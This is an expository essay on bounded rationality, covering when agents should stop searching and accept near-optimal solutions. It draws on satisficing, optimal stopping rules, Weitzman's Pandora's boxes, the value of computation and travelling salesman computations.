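# When bounded agents should accept near-optimal solutions, and whether a self-improving system would ever stop optimising

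## Optimal, near-optimal and good enough

For many problems, finding the best solution takes much more time, memory or computing power than finding one that is slightly worse. An agent with limited resources must therefore decide how long to keep looking, as well as what to do. Since the 1950s, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about when such an agent should accept less than the best solution. The same question arises for software that can improve itself, which might or might not run out of improvements worth making.

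The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a given set of stops. In December 2024 Keld Helsgaun, a computer scientist at Roskilde University, received an instance of it, a table of walking times between 81,998 bars in South Korea. About an hour later he had a tour of 15,399,990 seconds, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*. The next day he merged 47 tours into one of 15,386,177 seconds, which saved 0.09%, or just under four hours in a walk of 178 days.

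Proving that no other order of stops would save even one second took much longer. The number of possible tours is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes. Helsgaun and three colleagues completed the proof in March 2025, using about 44 years of processor time spread over many machines. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* presents the result. The route had not changed since the second day, so the later computing only showed that the search was over.

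Small routes take far less computing time than this. The University of Waterloo's *More Tours of South Korea* reports computing an optimal walk over 383 mountain peaks in 0.88 seconds. Concorde, the standard exact solver, needs seconds for up to about 1,000 stops and minutes to hours for some 3,000, according to *Solving the Clustered Traveling Salesman Problem via TSP methods* (2020). So a delivery firm with one van can compute its shortest route. A firm with several vans of limited capacity has a harder problem. Mai (2026), in *Exact Capacitated Vehicle Routing in Base-Two Exponential Time*, gives a method whose guaranteed running time grows roughly as 2 to the power of the number of customers, so each new customer about doubles it. At 60 customers that factor is around a billion billion. Real instances often take much less time than the worst-case guarantee, but a dispatcher with a fixed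 departure time can't count on that.

### The terms

Utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If utility equals the amount of money won or lost, the gamble is worth €5 on average. If the chance of losing is two-thirds, its average value is zero. A maximiser is an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility.

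A perfect maximiser would need complete information about its options and the ability to solve any optimisation problem they pose. A bounded agent doesn't have enough time, memory, information or computing power to do this. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gave the example of someone who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

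An optimal solution, with value U*, is one that no available alternative beats. A near-optimal solution is one whose value U falls short of U* by no more than a stated margin ε (epsilon), so that U ≥ U* − ε. Calling a solution near-optimal conveys very little unless the margin is given. For routes, where shorter is better, people usually give the margin as a percentage of the shortest length. Helsgaun's one-hour tour was near-optimal with a margin of 0.09%.

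A satisficer, by contrast, examines options until one meets a set standard, its aspiration level, and takes that one. If the aspiration level equals U* − ε, the satisficer accepts exactly the near-optimal options. But an agent can set an aspiration level without any estimate of U*, so a good enough option may be far below the best, or may be the best. The level may even be above U*, in which case no option will satisfy the agent unless it lowers the level.

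### Simon's house seller

The idea of satisficing goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, whose 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* set out to describe a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing capacity people and other organisms actually have. His main simplification was to replace a fine-grained scale of payoffs with a coarse one, in which an outcome is either satisfactory (1) or unsatisfactory (0). A man selling a house might regard $15,000 as an acceptable price, anything higher as satisfactory and anything lower as unsatisfactory.

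Simon himself raised the obvious objection that prices of $16,000 and $25,000 may both be very satisfactory, yet any sensible seller prefers the second. He first answered that the seller may never get to choose between them, because offers often arrive one at a time and he must accept or refuse each before he sees the next. His other answer was that a two-valued payoff (satisfactory or not) may be a fair approximation where extra money adds less and less utility. Only the second answer relies on extra money mattering less to the seller. Under the first, he may want the higher price as much as anyone, but he takes $16,000 because he doesn't know whether a better offer will come.

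The coarse scale saves a lot of work. Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions, looking for a move that led to a clearly won game instead of ranking every move. There were about 10²⁴ legal continuations sixteen moves ahead (eight by each player), and he needed to examine fewer than 100. This was a rough estimate from two positions, and the method depends on the player recognising a won position. A coarse scale also helps an agent whose goals have no common measure. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each without deciding how much salary a good climate is worth. Machine-learning engineers do something similar when they maximise a classifier's accuracy while keeping its running time and false-alarm rate within fixed limits.

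A satisfactory option may not exist. Simon's remedy was to let the aspiration level change with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) applies this to the house sale, where a run of low bids may lead the seller to lower his acceptable price and many bids just short of it may lead him to raise it. An agent that fails to find a satisfactory option can also widen its search, and Simon called an agent more persistent the more it does this instead of lowering its standard. Simon's appendix derives an early optimal stopping rule, which gives the best acceptance price for a seller who knows how future offers are distributed, though he doubted that ordinary sellers know this.

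### Gains that shrink

Search usually has diminishing returns, with each further unit of effort adding less than the one before, though it may always add something. Johnson and McGeoch (1995), in *The Traveling Salesman Problem*, measured this for tours of 1,000 randomly placed cities. They used the Lin-Kernighan algorithm, which improves a tour by exchanging some of its links for others. The first row below shows a single run. For the other rows, they disturbed the tour slightly and reran the algorithm, repeating this about 100, 316 and 1,000 times. They measured each tour's length against a lower bound, which no tour can be shorter than.

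| Running time | Length above the lower bound | Gain per extra second since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds | 2.01% | – |
| 5.1 seconds | 1.25% | 0.18 percentage points |
| 13.6 seconds | 0.99% | 0.03 percentage points |
| 39.7 seconds | 0.91% | 0.003 percentage points |

Johnson and McGeoch estimate that the shortest tour is 0.6 to 0.8% above the bound, so little remains to gain by the last row. They treat differences below 0.1 points with caution, so the size of the final improvement is uncertain. But the same flattening appears where the true optimum is known. In *Finding Tours in the TSP*, Applegate, Bixby and colleagues took the best of 25 runs on a problem with 3,038 stops. It averaged 0.190% above the optimum at ten seconds per run, 0.096% at a hundred seconds and 0.059% at a thousand.

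It is tempting to conclude from figures like these that the total gain must have a limit. That does not follow. Take a sequence in which each gain is half the one before:

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …

After n steps the total is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. It creeps towards 1 and never passes it, however long the search goes on. Now take a sequence whose gains also shrink towards zero, but more slowly:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

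This total has no limit, because the terms after the first two can be split into groups that each add more than 1/2. The first group, 1/3 + 1/4, is more than 1/2 because each term is at least 1/4. The next four terms, 1/5 to 1/8, also add more than 1/2, and so do the next eight. Each group is twice as long as the last, but there is always another group, so the total eventually passes any number. It grows very slowly, taking 12,367 steps to pass 10 and more than 272 million to pass 20.

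The difference matters little to an agent whose steps always use many resources, but a great deal to one whose steps come to need fewer. Suppose each step uses resources worth 0.01, in the same units as the gains. With halving gains, the agent stops after six steps, because the seventh would bring only 1/128. With the slower sequence, it stops after the hundredth, where the gain equals the value of the resources used. If that value falls a thousandfold, the agent with halving gains takes ten more steps and adds about 0.016 in total. The other takes 99,900 more steps and adds about 6.9, which is more than it gained in its first hundred.

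An observer also cannot tell the two kinds of sequence apart from the gains so far, because any thousand gains, however regular, could continue by halving or by following the slower pattern. Extrapolation assumes that one pattern persists, so proving that the total is finite requires an independent reason for a ceiling, a level that the quantity cannot exceed with any amount of effort.

Sometimes a proven bound limits how much improvement remains. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* lists record tours through 1,904,711 places around the world. The record fell by some 1,338 kilometres between September 2003 and November 2008, while the latest improvement, in October 2025, was 44 metres. Two tours in February 2021 cut the record by 14.6 kilometres, almost twice what researchers had managed between October 2011 and June 2020, so someone extrapolating in 2020 would have underestimated the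 gains to come. But a lower bound from 2007 shows that the current record is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible tour. Future improvements therefore cannot total more than about 3,538 kilometres, whatever their pace.

### Why a search ends

An agent may stop optimising for any of three reasons, which can look the same from outside. One reason is that nothing better exists. The Korean route, for example, is already the shortest possible under its table of walking times. An upper limit on results does not guarantee that an agent can reach a best one. If successive gains are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total never exceeds 1, but a better result is always available.

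Alternatively, a better option exists but is worth no more to the agent. Taken literally, Simon's two-valued payoff counts every price above $15,000 as 1, so the seller has no reason to wait for $25,000 even if waiting is free. Similarly, a chess player who has found a forced mate does not usually look for a second one. If the two-valued payoff is only an approximation, though, the seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, and something else must explain why he stops.

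Usually, an agent settles for a near-optimal option because finding a better one would take more time or computation than the improvement is worth. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, surveys programs that trade computing time against the quality of their answers. He says they are used where computing the optimal answer is not feasible or not economically desirable. Infeasibility is the extreme case, in which the computation would need more resources than the agent has.

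An agent that stopped optimising because continuing would take too much computation may have reason to start again, because the computation required can fall. The University of Waterloo reports that the proof for 49,603 American historic sites in 2016 took roughly 231 years of processor time, while the proof for the much larger Korean problem in 2025 took 44 years. It acknowledges that luck may have helped its methods on the Korean problem.

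There are four competing views on when it is rational to stop short of the best option. On the first, an agent should keep searching as long as it expects the next step to gain more than the time and effort spent on it are worth. Simon and those who follow him hold that a bounded agent usually cannot know when to stop by that rule, and should search until it finds an option that meets its aspiration level, the standard it has set for good enough. Defenders of bounded optimality judge an agent's program rather than its individual acts. They consider an agent rational if it runs the best program for its environment that its machine can run, even if that program sometimes chooses badly. The most permissive view allows an agent to settle for a good enough option even when getting a better one would take no extra effort, or when there is always a better option.

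## Stopping when search costs more than it gains

On the first of the four views, stopping is a decision like any other and depends on whether the next step is worth the resources it would use. On this view, a satisficer with the right aspiration level is an optimiser that has taken into account the resources used in searching.

One argument for the view is that free information can't make an agent worse off, averaged over everything it might learn. The agent can always ignore the information and act as it would have done anyway, and it will change its choice only if another option now has a higher expected utility. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes this as Bayesian lore, sometimes known as Good's Principle after the statistician I. J. Good. According to the lore, apparent exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning. If that is right, the only good reason for an agent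 to stop looking when it might find something better is that looking has a cost.

The economist George Stigler applied this reasoning to shopping in his 1961 article *The Economics of Information*. Sellers charge different prices for the same good, and a buyer must visit or telephone them to learn their prices. Each additional seller the buyer contacts lowers the best price they can expect to find, but by less each time. The buyer should therefore stop when the expected saving from one more enquiry is less than its cost.

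I. J. Good applied this stopping rule to thinking. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) recounts that he proposed in 1968 that a chess program should choose which lines of play to examine by how much each is likely to improve its move. He later used the term "Type II rationality" for maximising expected utility after allowing for the utility lost by thinking.

Simon conceded part of this. In a 1972 passage quoted in *Satisficing Decision Procedure and Optimal Consumption-Leisure Choice* (Malakhov, 2014), he wrote that a satisficing procedure can often become an optimising one if we add "a rule for fixing the aspiration level optimally". Not everyone would still call the result satisficing. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) describes a satisficer as an agent that does not optimise. The more important disagreement is about whether a bounded agent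 can have such a rule. The rule is easy to write down, at least in simple cases.

### The value of one more draw

Suppose an agent can draw options one at a time, paying c for each draw, and take the best of them whenever it stops. The value X of each option comes independently from a distribution that the agent knows. If its best option so far is worth z, another draw gains it X − z when X is higher and nothing otherwise. The expected gain is therefore the average of max(X − z, 0), which falls as z rises. The reservation value is the z at which this gain equals the cost:

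E[max(X − z, 0)] = c

An agent whose best option is worth less than z should draw again, and one whose best option is worth more should stop.

An agent can decide whether to keep searching by considering only one more draw, even when many remain. Dean shows this in *Bounded Rationality Lecture 1* by working backwards from the end. If one option is left, the comparison above is exact. If two are left and the agent's best so far is below z, it should draw, because drawing once and then stopping is better than stopping now. If its best is above z, a single draw isn't worth the cost, and a second won't be either, since its best option can't get worse. The same reasoning extends to three or more options, so the reservation value does not depend on how many remain.

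Take values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A draw beats z with probability 1 − z, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − z)/2 on average. The equation becomes

(1 − z)²/2 = c, so z = 1 − √(2c)

If the search cost c is 0.001 per draw, the stopping threshold z is about 0.955. An agent whose best option is worth 0.90 expects another draw to add 0.005, which is five times c. At 0.96 the expected gain is 0.0008, which is less than c, so the agent stops, even though one draw in 25 would be better.

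About one draw in 22 beats 0.955, so the agent makes about 22 draws on average. The option it accepts is worth 0.978 on average, halfway between 0.955 and 1. Subtracting 0.022 for the draws leaves a net value of 0.955, which equals z. The two match because an agent with an option worth exactly z is indifferent between keeping it and searching further.

On a common reading of Stigler, the buyer decides in advance how many sellers to try, which does less well. The best of n draws is worth n/(n + 1) on average, and at this cost the best choice of n is 31, which nets about 0.938. An agent committed to 31 draws must make all of them even if the first is worth 0.99, and it can't continue if all 31 are poor.

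If the cost of a draw falls a hundredfold, to 0.00001, the shortfall from 1 falls only tenfold because of the square root, which puts z at about 0.9955. The expected number of draws rises tenfold, to about 224, so the agent spends a tenth as much on search in total. It still stops short of the best possible value, as it would at any positive cost. If draws were free, it would have no reason to stop, because there would always be something better to find. These proportions apply to evenly spread values and would differ if good options were rarer or more common.

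The example also shows why a satisficer needs something like this calculation to set its aspiration level. With a level of 0.5, it would make two draws on average and net 0.748, over a fifth less than it could have netted. With a level of 0.999, it would make a thousand draws on average, and the search cost would slightly exceed the value of the option it finally took. *On Optimal Satisficing* (Bearden and Connolly, 2008) likewise computes the best satisficing policies for a simplified search problem and bounds how well such policies can perform.

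### Options that differ

Usually some options look more promising than others, or are easier to examine, so the agent must also decide where to look first. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem for what he called Pandora's boxes. Each closed box contains an unknown reward and has its own opening fee and distribution of possible rewards. Pandora may open as many boxes as she likes but keeps only the best reward.

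Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation value, using the same equation as before with that box's own cost and distribution. Pandora should open the closed box with the highest reservation value, and stop once her best reward so far exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. The calculation for one box does not involve the others, so adding a hundred boxes adds only a hundred small calculations. The number of possible opening orders grows much faster and soon becomes too large to compare them all.

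The best search order can be surprising. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop either or both of two technologies for making a product, but will use only one. Developing alpha costs 15 and yields savings of 100 or 55 with equal probability. Developing omega costs 20 and yields savings of 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. The firm should develop omega first, even though alpha costs less, has a higher average saving and can't fail completely.

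Without the development delays and interest that Weitzman included, alpha's reservation value is 70, because an even chance of gaining 30 more than that is worth the cost of 15. Omega's is 140, because a one-in-five chance of gaining 100 more is worth 20. Starting with omega nets 78 on average, and starting with alpha nets 75. As *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains, a firm that starts with alpha will go on to develop omega whatever it finds. A firm that starts with omega can stop if omega succeeds, so it has a one-in-five chance of saving alpha's cost of 15. With the delays and 10% interest per period, Weitzman's figures are 56.3 for starting with omega and 55.9 for starting with alpha.

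A box's reservation value depends only on the upper end of its reward distribution. A bad result leaves Pandora with her earlier best, so it doesn't matter how bad it is, whereas a very good result ends the search. Other things being equal, she should therefore open riskier boxes early.

Pandora opens the most promising boxes first, so the reward she is willing to accept falls as the search goes on. Simon's house seller also lowered his price after a run of poor bids, but because he was learning about the market. Pandora learns nothing about the remaining boxes as she searches, so a falling standard can be optimal even for an agent that knew every distribution from the start.

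Weitzman warned that his rule "does not readily generalize". For example, if the firm could develop only one technology, alpha would be the better choice. A larger difficulty arises when the contents of one box give information about another. Opening a poor box may then be worthwhile to learn about the other, and Weitzman saw no simple rule for such cases.

### Thinking as a kind of search

An agent can decide whether to keep computing in the same way. A chess player who examines another line of play uses time but may find a better move. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's 1991 definition of the value of computation: the expected improvement in the final decision from doing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. The agent should stop thinking and act when no computation has a positive value.

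Further thinking is useful only if it might change the decision, so a player gains nothing from a more precise estimate of the advantage of a move that is clearly best. When two moves are nearly equal, more thinking may well change the choice, but little depends on which one the player picks. Computation is most useful when the agent is unsure which option is best and the difference may be large.

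In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald used this idea in a program for the board game Othello. To keep the calculation manageable, they valued each search step as if it were the last before the move. The program soundly beat a standard alpha-beta search that judged positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

With many programs, the only choice is how long to let them run. An anytime algorithm has an answer ready whenever the user interrupts it, and the answer usually improves the longer it runs. Its performance profile shows how the expected quality of the answer depends on running time. *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement* (2013) plots three curves for such a program: the value of its answer, the cost of computing it, and the difference between them. The best time to stop is when that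 difference is greatest.

The travelling salesman tours of 1,000 cities in the previous section give a rough profile. Suppose a dispatcher considers a second of waiting as bad as 0.01 percentage points of extra tour length. Increasing the running time from 5.1 to 13.6 seconds shortens the tour by 0.26 points, which outweighs the extra wait, equivalent to 0.085 points. Increasing it again to 39.7 seconds shortens the tour by only 0.08 points more, which is less than the further wait, equivalent to 0.26 points. The best of the four running times measured is therefore 13.6 seconds.

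A profile is an average, however, and a particular run may be going much better or worse. In *Monitoring and Control of Anytime Algorithms* (2001), Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein replaced the single curve with a table of probabilities that gives the chance of reaching each quality after another interval, given the current quality. They then worked backwards from the latest possible finishing time to calculate whether to stop or continue at each quality and time. The value of continuing includes the option to stop at a later check. Because checking the quality can take time, their method also calculates how long to run before checking again.

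### When one step is not enough

Russell and Wefald acknowledged that their shortcut of valuing each computation as if it were the last does not always work. It can fail because a computation may be worthless alone but valuable when combined with a second.

Suppose an agent has a familiar method that succeeds 70% of the time and a new one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A success is worth 1, and each simulated trial of the new method subtracts 0.001. Without any trials, the agent would choose the familiar method, because the new one's expected success rate is 50%. One successful trial would raise that rate to two-thirds, still below 70%. No single trial can change the decision, so an agent that looks only one step ahead would run no trials, however little each one subtracted.

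Two successful trials, however, raise the expected rate to 75%. This has a one in three chance of happening and would improve the agent's prospects by 0.05, so the average gain is about 0.017. The agent needs the second trial only if the first succeeds, so it expects to run one and a half trials, at a total cost of 0.0015. Looking two steps ahead, it finds a gain about eleven times the cost.

Hay and colleagues prove that an agent looking only one step ahead can stop too early but never too late, because whenever it would continue, an optimal agent would too. They also show that it is right to stop when no further computing could bring it to a point where it would continue. The draws between 0 and 1 satisfy this condition, because once an agent's best option is above the reservation value, it stays above it. The simulations fail it, because after one success a second trial is worth running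 even if no others follow.

An optimal agent also stops simulating eventually. For choices like this one, Hay and colleagues derive a limit on the number of trials, which here is 207. In other cases there is no fixed limit. If the familiar method succeeds half the time and the new one either one-third or two-thirds of the time, an optimal agent with cheap enough trials keeps testing the new one until its successes and failures differ by two. If they keep evening out, testing can go on for any length of time and may cost more than the decision was worth. Continuing is still rational, because the money already spent can't be recovered. The average number of trials, however, can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a trial.

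The same problem comes up in machine learning, where engineers must choose settings such as the learning rate before training a model. Testing one combination may take hours of computing. Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to build a statistical model of how performance depends on the settings, then picks the next combination to test. *The Gittins Index* (2025) describes this as Pandora's problem with correlated boxes, the case for which Weitzman had no simple rule.

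*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) adapts Weitzman's rule by recalculating every reservation value after each test. The engineer stops when no untested combination has an expected improvement worth its cost. Xie and colleagues prove that, if the statistical model is correct, this is on average at least as good as stopping after the first test. This guarantee is much weaker than Weitzman's because it doesn't establish that the rule is optimal. The rule was among the best three of seven stopping rules on 21 to 28 of 35 tuning tasks, depending on the cost of computing and the method of choosing tests. On two of three image datasets in another benchmark, cruder rules did better, including one that stops after five tests without improvement.

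Vu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization*, measured how much this one-step rule loses by stopping early. They studied training runs that an engineer can pause and resume, so each decision concerns one more increment of training. An increment that is not worth its cost by itself may still show that further training, or another candidate, is worthwhile. In 840 cases small enough to solve exactly, the rule's decision to stop was optimal 72.5% of the time and lost less than the cost of one increment 89.8% of the time. Most of the loss occurred when the cost of training was low.

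Vu and colleagues then added a correction to the one-step rule, which checks before each stop whether two increments together would be worthwhile. If the statistical model is correct, this correction can't lower the expected result. On recorded training runs, across 21 combinations of benchmark and cost, the corrected rule did significantly better than the one-step rule in two and significantly worse in three, presumably because the model misjudged how those runs would continue. Improving the model's assumptions about how candidates resemble each other helped more reliably, raising the one-step rule's average result across the 21 combinations. The correction also takes more computing than the one-step rule, and they do not count that as a cost.

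### An experiment with sums

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) tested whether people search in this way. They asked 22 students at New York University to choose among sums written out in words, such as "four plus eight minus four". Each sum was worth its total in dollars, so the best choice did not depend on taste, but finding it took effort. The sums had three or seven operations, and each round offered 10, 20 or 40 sums with no time limit. The students had seen a graph of the distribution of values, which was the same in every round. At the end, they received the value of their choices in two randomly chosen rounds.

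Over 657 rounds, the students missed the best option 38% of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 per round, or 17% of the maximum available. Caplin and colleagues also estimated the reservation value that best fitted the students' decisions to continue or stop, which was possible because students often selected one sum and then switched to a better one before submitting.

| Options | Operations per sum | Missed the best | Average loss | Estimated reservation value |
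|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7% | $0.41 | $10.05 |
| 10 | 7 | 24% | $1.69 | $8.41 |
| 20 | 3 | 22% | $1.10 | $11.73 |
| 20 | 7 | 56% | $4.00 | $8.39 |
| 40 | 3 | 29% | $2.30 | $16.38 |
| 40 | 7 | 65% | $7.12 | $10.39 |

In a second experiment, 76 other students were paid according to what they had selected at a random, undisclosed moment within two minutes, which gave them a reason to keep their selection on the best sum they had found so far. Sixty-eight of them switched from worse to better sums far more often than chance would produce, as expected if people evaluate options one at a time. A rule of stopping at a fixed reservation value for each type of round correctly described about 86% of decisions to stop or continue with short sums and 78% with long ones, compared with 50% for random stopping. Students who found a high value early tended to finish early, so they were not simply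 stopping after a set time.

So the students did behave like satisficers, and they rightly set lower reservation values for longer sums, which take more effort to evaluate. But the reservation value should not have depended on the number of options, and for short sums it rose from $10.05 with 10 options to $16.38 with 40. If the students valued each extra dollar equally, $10.05 would be optimal if checking a sum cost them about 32 cents, and $16.38 if it cost about 6 cents, yet the sums were no easier in the larger sets.

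In the second experiment, further search became less likely to affect the payment as the two minutes passed, so an optimal searcher would have steadily lowered its standard. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that the students did this. They suggest that the students may have been satisficing for Simon's original reason, using a rule of thumb that works well enough in many settings without fine-tuning it for each one. The students may also have had only a vague idea of how burdensome they found the search, which was not shown to them on a graph.

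### What the agent has to know

The main objection to this view is that an agent needs to know the cost of search and the distribution of options before it can calculate a reservation value. A person looking for a house or a job usually has only a rough idea of both.

An agent often needs to know the cost only roughly. In the example with values between 0 and 1, an agent that overestimates the cost fivefold sets its reservation value at 0.90, and one that underestimates it fivefold sets it at 0.98. Each nets 0.94, compared with 0.955 for an agent that knows the true cost. Both do slightly better than an agent using the best fixed sample size, which requires knowing the cost exactly.

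Errors about the distribution can be much worse. Suppose the agent believes that values go up to 1 when none is above 0.95. It sets its reservation value at 0.955 and never finds an acceptable option. If it doesn't revise its belief, it will keep spending resources on draws indefinitely.

Defenders of the view reply that an agent can learn the distribution while it searches. If values went up to 1, the chance that none of 100 draws exceeded 0.955 would be about 1%. After such a run, an agent that had allowed for a lower maximum should consider one far more likely than before, and should lower its standard. An optimal searcher that learns this way is much like Simon's satisficer, whose aspiration level also adjusts to the offers received. In *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown* (1974), the economist Michael Rothschild found that, for a broad class of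 prior beliefs, a buyer who learns from each price should still have a reservation price at every stage, and will revise it as more prices come in.

Rothschild also showed that this isn't true of all beliefs. A buyer might pay one cent per enquiry and think that either every seller charges $3, or 99% charge $1 and the rest charge $2. If the first seller asks $3, the buyer should accept, because no one is cheaper. If the first seller asks $2, the buyer should refuse, because the next will almost certainly ask $1. No aspiration level can make the buyer accept the higher price and reject the lower one, though doing so is rational.

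To learn, the agent also needs prior beliefs about which distributions are possible, and if it has ruled out the true one, more evidence may not help. Even with suitable beliefs, its early estimates can be unreliable. In their main experiments, Xie and colleagues did not let any stopping rule take effect during the first 20 tests, because the statistical model changed too much in that period to give a stable signal. They set this waiting period by convention rather than calculating it from the costs and benefits of waiting.

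The cost of search can also be uncertain, but this is easier to handle. Weitzman showed that if costs vary independently of everything else, Pandora can use their averages, and Xie and colleagues say that their guarantee still holds when expected costs replace known ones. Neither calculation includes the cost of working out when to stop. For an agent that must learn about many related options as it goes, this can be harder than the original choice, and deciding how much effort to spend on it raises the same question.

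## Satisficing because the best stopping point cannot be known

Herbert Simon doubted that real sellers could calculate the best acceptance price for a house. In a passage that Artinger and colleagues quote, he wrote that they would need "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of future offers. Once a seller has a price in mind, however he arrived at it, he only has to check whether an offer meets it.

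Simon's followers, among them the economist Reinhard Selten and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, hold that nobody can compute the best amount of search outside a narrow class of well-understood problems. On their view, agents who use an aspiration level are applying a different standard of choice, not trying to approximate an optimum. A satisficer and an optimiser may still stop at the same option, but the philosopher David Schmidtz points out in *Rationality Within Reason* (1992) that they do so for different reasons and on different information. The optimiser stops because she believes further search would not be worthwhile, and the satisficer because he believes what he has is good enough.

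### What the agent knows

Whether an agent can compute its best choice depends on how much it knows about the problem. Artinger and colleagues distinguish four situations.

| Situation | What the agent knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Every option, every possible outcome and the probabilities | A lottery with published odds |
| Ambiguity | Every option and possible outcome, but not the probabilities | A draw from an urn with an unknown mix of colours |
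| Intractability | Every option and possible outcome, but there are too many to work out which option is best | Chess, with about 10¹²⁰ possible games |
| Uncertainty | Only some of the possible outcomes | A picnic, where something unforeseen may happen |

Pandora's boxes are a case of risk because their costs and distributions are known. The picnic example comes from Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie much of modern expected utility theory. Artinger and colleagues read him as saying that the theory should not be applied to such problems as the picnic.

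An agent can sometimes have an optimal stopping rule without knowing how the values of its options are distributed. Suppose it sees 100 options in random order, must accept or reject each on the spot, and can only rank each one against those before it. The statisticians John Gilbert and Frederick Mosteller showed in 1966 that the agent has the best chance of getting the top option if it rejects about the first 37 and then accepts the first one that is better than all of them. It gets the top option about 37% of the time this way. The agent must know how many options there are and that their order is random, and the rule treats the second-best option as no better than the worst.

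It is also sometimes possible to find the best option among a huge number. Exact solvers can easily find the shortest route through 50 cities, for example, as the Korean mountain walk showed. Artinger and colleagues say this problem would require a search through more than 10⁶² routes, but exact solvers do not examine routes one at a time.

Even when full optimisation is infeasible, an agent can still weigh the benefit of another step against the resources it uses. Xavier Gabaix and colleagues (2006) had people choose among eight options with nine attributes each, uncovering the attributes one by one. Nobody could calculate the best order, but the participants behaved much as if they were looking one step ahead and stopping when the next inspection was not worthwhile. The case for satisficing as a separate standard is therefore strongest under uncertainty, when an agent can't list the possible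 outcomes and so can't calculate the benefit of even one more step.

### Good enough as a separate standard

The agent could fill in the missing information with assumptions. It could assume that offers follow a bell curve, list the outcomes it happens to think of, and compute a stopping point that is best only in that assumed world. In his Nobel lecture, Simon said that decision makers can look for optimal solutions to a simplified world or satisfactory solutions to a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. On this account the optimiser also satisfices, because it settles for a good enough model of its problem. It has no proof that this does less damage than settling for a good enough option.

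Selten also did without a single scale of value. In the procedure he developed with Heinz Sauermann in 1962, the agent has a separate aspiration level for each attribute, like the job seeker with minimums for salary, climate and prestige. After examining each post, she raises some of the levels it met or lowers some it missed, in an order of priority that can change during the search. When she can't raise the levels further, she takes the post that meets them all. She has no overall utility in this model, so her choice can't fall short of a best value, and she can't compare the expected gain from another draw with its cost.

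A critic could reply that whenever she lowers her standard for salary instead of climate, she reveals a rate of exchange between the two. But that rate may depend on the order in which the posts come up, in which case no single utility function would fit her choices. There is some evidence that people choose this way. Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe (2012) tracked people's eye movements as they chose between familiar brands of instant noodles. A model with a separate aspiration level for each attribute predicted their behaviour much better than one based on expected utility.

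### Deciding how to decide

More generally, even when a problem is well defined, if thinking takes time or effort, an agent must decide how much of it to do, and that decision also takes thought. Lipman (1991) illustrates this in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* with a choice between $100 and a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't.

Suppose the agent considers the two cases equally likely. If it chooses now, it gets $100 on average either way. If it first learned whether the number was prime, it would get $200 half the time and $100 otherwise, so the answer is worth up to $50. The agent now faces a series of choices:

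1. It must choose between the $100 and the prize.
2. It can choose how to deliberate, for example by testing the number by hand, using a computer or not testing it at all. It may not know how long each method takes or how reliable it is.
3. It can choose how to pick a method, perhaps by buying a book of algorithms.
4. It can choose how long to spend looking for such a book, and so on without end.

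The theory of optimal search assumes that an agent chooses imperfectly among its options, because finding the best one would take too much effort, but chooses perfectly when to stop searching. Lipman sees no obvious reason why the second choice should be easier. If every rational choice required an earlier rational choice about how to make it, the agent could never begin.

This regress is also a problem for satisficers. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that an agent should at some level stop deliberating and satisfice. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, replies that a satisficer also has to choose where to set the aspiration level, which options to examine first and when to adjust the level, and can deliberate about each of these choices. The regress is therefore a reason to doubt that a bounded agent can always find its optimal stopping point, but it is not a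 particular reason to use aspiration levels.

Lipman's own answer is to keep adding levels until nothing new appears. He starts with the available acts, then adds every procedure for choosing among them, every procedure for choosing among those procedures, and so on. At each stage he also adds the agent's uncertainty about the new options. He asks whether this process reaches a fixed point, where the agent's options already include every way of resolving its uncertainty.

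Adding all the finite levels is generally not enough. A procedure that performs one computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on forever is not in any finite level, because it draws on all of them. Lipman therefore adds further levels, numbered with transfinite numbers, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. He proves that a long enough sequence of levels always reaches a fixed point. His proof needs a limit on how much a single computation can reveal, because otherwise the possible computations would always outnumber the states that the model uses to describe the agent's uncertainty.

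At the fixed point, the agent takes whichever option it perceives as best, which might be to accept the $100 without further thought. The agent does not work through the levels itself, because only the modeller uses the sequence, to reach a complete description. Lipman has shown that economists can describe a bounded agent as optimising without contradicting themselves. His result doesn't help the agent find a good stopping point, since he allows that its perceptions may be "highly imperfect, even totally inaccurate". A satisficer who thinks it best to take the first acceptable option is also optimising in this sense, so the theorem doesn't show which of the two views is right.

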